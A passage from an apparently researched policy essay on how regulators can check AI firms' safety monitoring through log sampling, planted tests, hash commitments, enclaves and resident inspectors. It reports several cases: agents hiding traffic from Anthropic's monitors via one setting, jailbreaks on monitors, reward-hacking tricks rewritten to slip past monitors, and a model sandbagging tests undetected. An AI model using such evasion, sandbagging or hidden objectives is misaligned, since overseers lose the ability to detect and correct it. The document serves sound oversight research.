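Outsiders also have a harder time checking how an AI model behaves in real use than the Volkswagen researchers had with cars. The researchers could measure a car on the road themselves, but the nearest equivalent for an AI model is a record of what it did for real users, which the developer usually holds. Hsu and Arnesen could make their comparison because they had anonymised logs from Codex.

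### The case for relying on firms' own reports

Despite these problems, regulators have good reasons to rely partly on what firms report. The firm usually learns of a failure first, knows where the logs are, and can start repairs before an official makes a request. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses mathematically how a law can encourage such reports by offering a lower penalty to those who make them.

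Suppose the fine for an offence is $10 million and the authority catches one offender in ten. An offender who stays silent pays $1 million on average. If the authority charges those who confess slightly less than $1 million, confessing is cheaper. The law still deters the offence almost as well, because a firm considering it faces nearly the same expected cost. Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages. The authority saves the expense of detecting people who report themselves, and offenders face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. The second advantage is probably worth less to a large company than to an individual.

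The scheme works only if the authority has a real chance of catching firms that don't report themselves. If it caught one offender in 100, staying silent would cost a firm $100,000 on average, and no firm acting purely on cost would report itself if the fine for doing so were higher than that. The fine for not reporting also has to be large. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the fine for a firm that reports itself could be no more than $50,000 under SB 53, but up to €30 million for a company facing a €600 million fine under the EU's AI Act.

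AI agents create a further difficulty because a firm can report only what it knows about, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Reducing the penalty for firms that report offences gives them no reason to improve their monitoring if better monitoring would mainly give them more offences to report. The authority would have to penalise poor monitoring separately, so it would need to be able to judge the monitoring.

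In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied whether American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to do so if they and their competitors were under heavy regulatory surveillance. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

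The two findings are compatible, because a plant can expect regular inspections without facing a threat over a particular violation. AI firms are closer to the reverse position. OpenAI announced its outside assessors on the day California sued it, while no authority was regularly inspecting its live safety systems. The comparison suggests that occasional lawsuits are a poor substitute for routine inspection, but it doesn't show that OpenAI will break its commitments, because inspecting a chatbot is very different from inspecting a factory.

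Short and Toffel also found that plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. An environmental agency can use such records to decide which plants to trust and which to inspect more often. AI regulators can't yet do this with much confidence, because most rules on live safety systems are too new for firms to have a record of complying with them.

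## How a regulator can check evidence the firm holds

Without a compliance record, a regulator has to check a firm's evidence directly. Auditors, nuclear inspectors and bank examiners have done this for decades, and several of their methods would suit an AI firm's live safety system. Each method depends on something the firm controls, such as a complete list of cases or a working login.

### Sampling the log

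Suppose a chatbot firm promises that a person reads every flagged threat within an hour, and its log for the year contains a million flags. A regulator draws 3,000 of them at random and finds that reviewers opened every one in time. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of finding no failures in the sample would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. The regulator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Dividing three by the sample size gives this figure quickly.

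That is a strong result, but 0.1 per cent of a million is still 1,000 threats that may have waited too long.

The regulator should draw the sample at random, because a sample chosen by the firm can't show how often its system fails. If the system failed in 50,000 of a million cases, the firm could fill a sample of 3,000 entirely from the other 950,000, whereas a random sample would probably include about 150 failures. The regulator should also pick the cases only after the firm can no longer change the log. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for verifying AI training, works this way so that the company under audit can't predict which parts an examiner will open.

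A clean sample is weaker evidence if the examiner misses failures. If the examiner recognises only half of them, 3,000 clean cases support an upper limit of 0.2 per cent on the failure rate, not 0.1. Records of AI agents' work are particularly hard to read critically. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) carefully altered one passage in each of 115 such records. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, detected 37 per cent of the alterations. One AI model detected 85 per cent, but it also flagged 42 per cent of the untouched records as altered.

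### Planting test cases

The regulator can estimate how much the filter misses by sending it messages that the regulator has already classified. A sample of flagged messages can't be used for this because it leaves out the ones the filter missed. If the regulator sends 200 threats and the filter flags 150, the estimated recall is 75 per cent. The standard error is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200, or about 3 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 69 to 81 per cent. With 800 messages the interval would shrink to about 72 to 78 per cent.

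The interval accounts for chance but not for unrealistic test messages. Anthropic found that its monitors reliably caught about 90 per cent of the known tricks by which a model earns reward in training without doing the task properly. It then had a model rewrite the tricks repeatedly while reading the monitor's reasoning, and about 40 per cent of those tested fell below the severity threshold. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard. A test of a threat filter should be harder than an official's first attempt but easier than one in which the attacker can see the filter's reasoning. Real cases from police and clinicians, with the identifying details changed, would be a sensible place to start.

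Planted cases can also test whether a message reaches the filter. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. Changing a single setting made an agent's traffic look as if it came from a different program, which greatly reduced the chance that Anthropic would monitor it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The monitors also missed agents that other agents had launched, and simple jailbreaks worked on the monitors even after a warning. The published account doesn't mention any test of what happens after a flag. A regulator could test this by recording when a human opened each planted case.

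A filter for child abuse images has to be tested without real images, because sending them would be a crime in most countries. The law may need to authorise milder deceptions too. A convincing fake threat could bring armed police to somebody's door, so one senior person at the firm could hold a sealed list of the test accounts and stop any referral of them to the police. Reviewers should know that tests happen but not when. The regulator should also spread the cases out, since 200 fake threats on one Sunday night could delay the response to a real one.

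### Fixing the log in place

A firm that expects an inspection might alter its log beforehand. A hash, which is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, makes such changes detectable. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash.

Suppose the firm calculates the hash of its log every midnight and sends the hash to the regulator, who learns nothing about the conversations from it. In June the regulator asks for the log of 3 March and calculates the hash again. If someone at the firm has changed a nine-hour delay in the log to 40 minutes since the first hash was sent, the two hashes won't match.

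The firm can prove that individual entries are in the log without handing over the whole log. It hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. As *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) explains, the firm can then open one entry and prove that it was in the log when the final hash was computed, without revealing the others. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. The regulator could receive the nightly hash, then choose its 3,000 entries and see only those. Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, already relies on Merkle trees, according to *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026).

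A firm could commit to a filter's threshold in a similar way. A plain hash of "0.80" would be easy to crack, because anyone could hash every number from 0.00 to 1.00 and look for a match. The commitment schemes in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) avoid this by mixing in a random number. The schemes are meant to stop a company from passing an audit with one model and then quietly using another.

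None of these checks helps with an entry the firm never logged. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a programming agent's records, then made the software falsify the records as it wrote them. The software left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the hashes still verified in all 28.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that better hashes and signatures can't reveal a threat the firm never logged. If one threat doesn't reach a reviewer and the firm leaves it out of the log, the log, hashes and signatures are identical to those from a version of the same day in which every threat was reviewed. Nobody who has only those records can tell which version happened. A single authenticated failure can disprove the firm's promise that every threat reaches a reviewer, but proving the promise requires evidence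 that the log is complete.

The same distinction applies to test results. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam et al., 2026) separates integrity from truthfulness. A signed hash can show that a firm hasn't changed its reported recall since signing (integrity), but not that it measured recall on a fair set of messages (truthfulness). The paper proposes that independent auditors rerun the test on the same hashed data. This would expose a false score, but if the firm chose easy messages, the rerun would give the same inflated result, so the auditors should add their own messages.

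To find missing entries, an examiner needs a record that somebody else wrote. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of what passed between the model and the software running it. By comparing this ledger with the records being checked, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. They also found that one widely used program, unmodified, had dropped some of the model's replies in 19 of 28 runs, although nobody had intended to hide anything.

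A regulator can check an AI firm's record of referrals to the police against the police's own record of what they received. Private chats may have no second record, but the regulator can create part of one by planting test messages and keeping a copy of what it sent. If it planted 200 messages and the firm left a random 5 per cent of all messages out of its log, the chance that all 200 would appear there would be less than 1 in 25,000. This check wouldn't catch a firm that omitted only embarrassing cases, or one that recognised the regulator's accounts, as Volkswagen's software recognised official emissions tests.

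### Asking questions without copying the data

Some questions can be answered only from the whole log, but giving the regulator a year of private conversations would be excessive. A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a sealed part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how it could let one party test another's model while each keeps its sensitive material hidden.

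The same method would work for logs. The regulator's program could count how many flags waited more than an hour on each night in March and return 31 numbers. The enclave could first check the log against the hashes from March, so the firm couldn't load an edited copy. It couldn't detect entries missing from both the log and the hashes.

Even totals can reveal information about individuals. If 12 flagged users live in a small town and 11 of them are over 20, the regulator learns that the other is 20 or younger. The approved code should therefore refuse to report on very small groups or to answer pairs of questions whose answers differ by one or two people. Existing chips also may not withstand attacks by a determined government, which worries Scher and Thiergart because they are considering treaties between states. This risk matters less when the suspected cheat is a company.

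No regulator appears to have publicly reported using an enclave to query a frontier developer's live logs. The closest real trials, METR's three weeks at Anthropic and the outside investigators' six days at OpenAI, took place in ordinary rooms. Other fields have long inspected evidence this way. Charnock and colleagues point out that in American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer, take no copies and leave a record of every visit. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank, with read-only access to its systems. A locked room is slower than an enclave, but an examiner who sees something odd can ask staff on site about it.

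### Checking with people outside the log

Police files can provide a test set that the firm had no part in choosing. Suppose the police know of 50 people who were charged over violent threats and had discussed the threats with the firm's chatbot. If the firm's filter had flagged 30 of them beforehand, its recall for this group was 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 46 to 73. The cases are real, but the group isn't typical because it leaves out everyone the police never caught.

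Complaints are more one-sided, because people whom the firm wrongly bans have good reason to complain, but nobody complains about a threat they never heard of. Complaints may also fall only because the firm has moved the complaint form. A regulator can still use them to check the firm's log. If it receives 100 complaints directly, it can ask the firm to produce the log entry for each one, as it can with reports from victims.

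Staff can explain things that logs don't record, such as why a team stopped reading one of its queues. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective because they can verify many kinds of claim. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may informally tell an examiner about concerns they haven't raised with management. This is a good reason for a regulator to have someone in the building, though firms may see it as a risk. Witnesses can be mistaken or bear a grudge, so an examiner should use their accounts to find particular log entries and messages. Witnesses also need legal protection, which in California covers only some employees.

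### Inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors inside nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Each plant has at least two. They visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety concerns from employees. In late 2022 there were about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

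The NRC tries to stop its inspectors from becoming too friendly with the people they inspect. An inspector can stay at one plant for no more than seven years and should avoid social events with its staff. The NRC also instructs inspectors to spend at least a week a year inspecting elsewhere, and to vary their night and weekend visits so that nobody can predict them (NRC, 2026). An inspector at an AI firm could also make unpredictable night visits to find out what happens to a flag raised at night.

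An NRC employee told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems. The claim is plausible, but the employee made it while the agency was considering cutting inspections. In March 2026 the agency cut baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent but kept two resident inspectors at each plant, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. It justified the cut by citing 25 years of safe operation under its current system, and AI firms have no comparable record.

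Better evidence comes from American banking, where a regional supervisor of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 and 37 of its 48 supervision staff refused to go. *When All The Examiners Left* (Bank Director, 2020) reports that two field agents were left to cover almost 500 thrifts. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) found that these thrifts then took much more risk than thrifts elsewhere under identical rules, and that more of them failed. The extra risk-taking stopped after examiners arrived from other parts of the country two years later. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), adds that the failures cost more, partly because the authorities took longer to close insolvent thrifts. Since the rules hadn't changed, the loss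 of examiners is the most likely cause.

That experiment shows the value of having examiners, but the evidence for putting them on site is weaker. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, predicted banks' confidential ratings from observable information, then measured how far examiners' ratings departed from the predictions. On-site examiners departed slightly more than remote ones, by 0.027 of a grade, or 12 per cent of the average departure. The difference appeared mainly at privately held banks, about which outsiders know least. AI firms probably resemble those banks more than listed ones, because they publish so little about their live safety systems.

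Beyhaghi and colleagues attribute the departures partly to private information and partly to personal judgement. Some examiners are consistently tougher than others, and examiners as a group had become more lenient again before the 2023 bank failures. An AI firm's rating could also depend partly on which inspector it got.

Supervisors who work inside a firm can also come to defer to it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to investigate its failings before the financial crisis. It had offices inside the major banks, but its staff often lacked the initiative to act on what they saw, sometimes partly because of those offices, CU Times (2014) reported. Another CU Times article (2014) quotes a supervisor who told Beim's team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in." Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the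 firms it regulates. A seven-year limit is a weak defence if capture can begin that quickly.

Keith Noreika, who ran another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), for part of 2017, didn't accept that working on site leads to capture, according to American Banker. The OCC dropped a plan to move examiners out of the big banks. Noreika had seen examiners at work when he was a lawyer for banks, but representing the banks they examined may also have influenced his view.

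The OCC's other precautions don't depend on who is right. According to GAO (2019), Congress's audit office, the OCC rotates the lead examiner at each large bank every five years and has different staff review the findings before the bank receives them. It also tightened its rules on documenting examinations after GAO recommended that examiners keep their drafts, so that a later reader could see whether a criticism had been dropped before the final letter. AI regulators could require their examiners to keep drafts at almost no cost.

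Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants a few outsiders permanently inside each AI developer, reading its Slack messages and logs and talking to executives. The main argument for this is that a finding about a monitor may be outdated within weeks. Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessment, with public reports at least every quarter. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, would have government examiners do the checking first and let accredited private firms assist only once the market for their services can resist capture.

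However, nuclear plants stay in one place and change slowly. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that the bank-supervisor model fails at national borders. A resident inspector in San Francisco would help regulators in California or Washington much more than those in Ottawa. The paper also warns that a checklist fails when the AI system being examined can read it and plan around it.

### What behavioural tests can't settle

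Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026) that even well-designed tests can't show that a model lacks something regulators want ruled out, such as a hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective whenever it is tested gives the same answers as a model that never had one.

How much a passed test should reassure a regulator depends on how often a model with a hidden objective would fail it. Suppose the regulator starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has such an objective, and that a model without one would never fail. If a model with one would fail half the time, a pass lowers the suspicion to about 5 per cent. If it would always pass, the suspicion stays at 10 per cent however many tests the regulator runs. Nobody knows which of these assumptions is nearer the truth.

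Seth and Sankarapu want examiners to look inside the model as well. One of their methods is a linear probe, a simple program trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. They propose a voluntary pilot in which an independent verifier reruns such tests inside a secure enclave and publishes the result even if it is bad. They say current enclaves could run some of the tests on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but not the full set on models with more than 405 billion.

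The objection they take most seriously is that this might replace one kind of weak evidence with another. A probe may respond to something that accompanies deception rather than to deception itself, and a firm could train its model to score well on the probe. They answer that several independent methods should have to agree, and that if the pilot fails, governments should demand less ambitious claims. This answer leaves a regulator with very little to use today.

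A better reply comes from research on AI control, which aims to keep harm unlikely even if a model has a hidden objective. Under this approach, the regulator can use planted cases to measure whether monitors catch harmful actions and whether staff respond, without needing to know the model's objective. Seth and Sankarapu object that control limits the risk only while the safeguards hold, and that laws often require evidence about the model itself. They are right about the safeguards but seem to overstate what the laws require. SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act require developers to assess and manage serious risks, but not to prove that a hidden objective is absent.

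Their argument therefore has limited force for most of a live safety system. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, and a filter's recall on threats from human users is surely one of those. The argument has much more force for systems that monitor AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when told to, could deliberately do badly in tests without alerting even the monitors designed to notice this. Planted cases written by people may be much easier to catch than anything such a model would try, so a monitor's recall on them is best read as an upper limit on its recall on the model's own attempts.

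### Staff, money and expertise

Reading conversations takes less staff time than stationing inspectors at developers. At five minutes each, 3,000 conversations take 250 hours to read. A regulator that drew a sample of that size every quarter from each of six developers would need 6,000 hours a year, or about four full-time readers. Two resident inspectors at each developer would add 12 people. The EU's AI Office, which had 40 staff working on AI safety in June, could do both if it gave up some of its other work.

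Agents are more expensive to check. US CAISI's whole annual budget would cover the computing for only 25 investigations like the one into the Hugging Face attack, with nothing left for salaries. The three main federal bank regulators in the United States reported or budgeted about $3.9 billion for supervision in 2019 and 2020, according to figures that Beyhaghi and colleagues cite. AI regulators need far less than that, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with the thousands of banks those agencies supervise.

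Skilled people will probably be harder to find than money. Someone who can spot the flaw that METR found at Anthropic could also get a job there, very likely for more than a government pays. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified to do this work, and that on-site assessments may take their staff away from testing models before release. They also suggest a waiting period before an examiner can join a competitor of the developer. The United States already makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Such rules protect independence but make the job less attractive to the people a regulator needs.

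A regulator could pay better salaries by charging the industry. An article from CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI regulator modelled on the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. This testing alone wouldn't cover the filters and reviewers used after release, so the regulator would need a wider remit as well as a bigger budget.

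Industry funding creates a risk of capture. GAO warns that a regulator may treat banks leniently to attract and keep those whose fees fund it. Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI regulator could lose a large part of its income if one left. A levy set by law, which firms had to pay whichever regulator they preferred, would remove most of that pressure.
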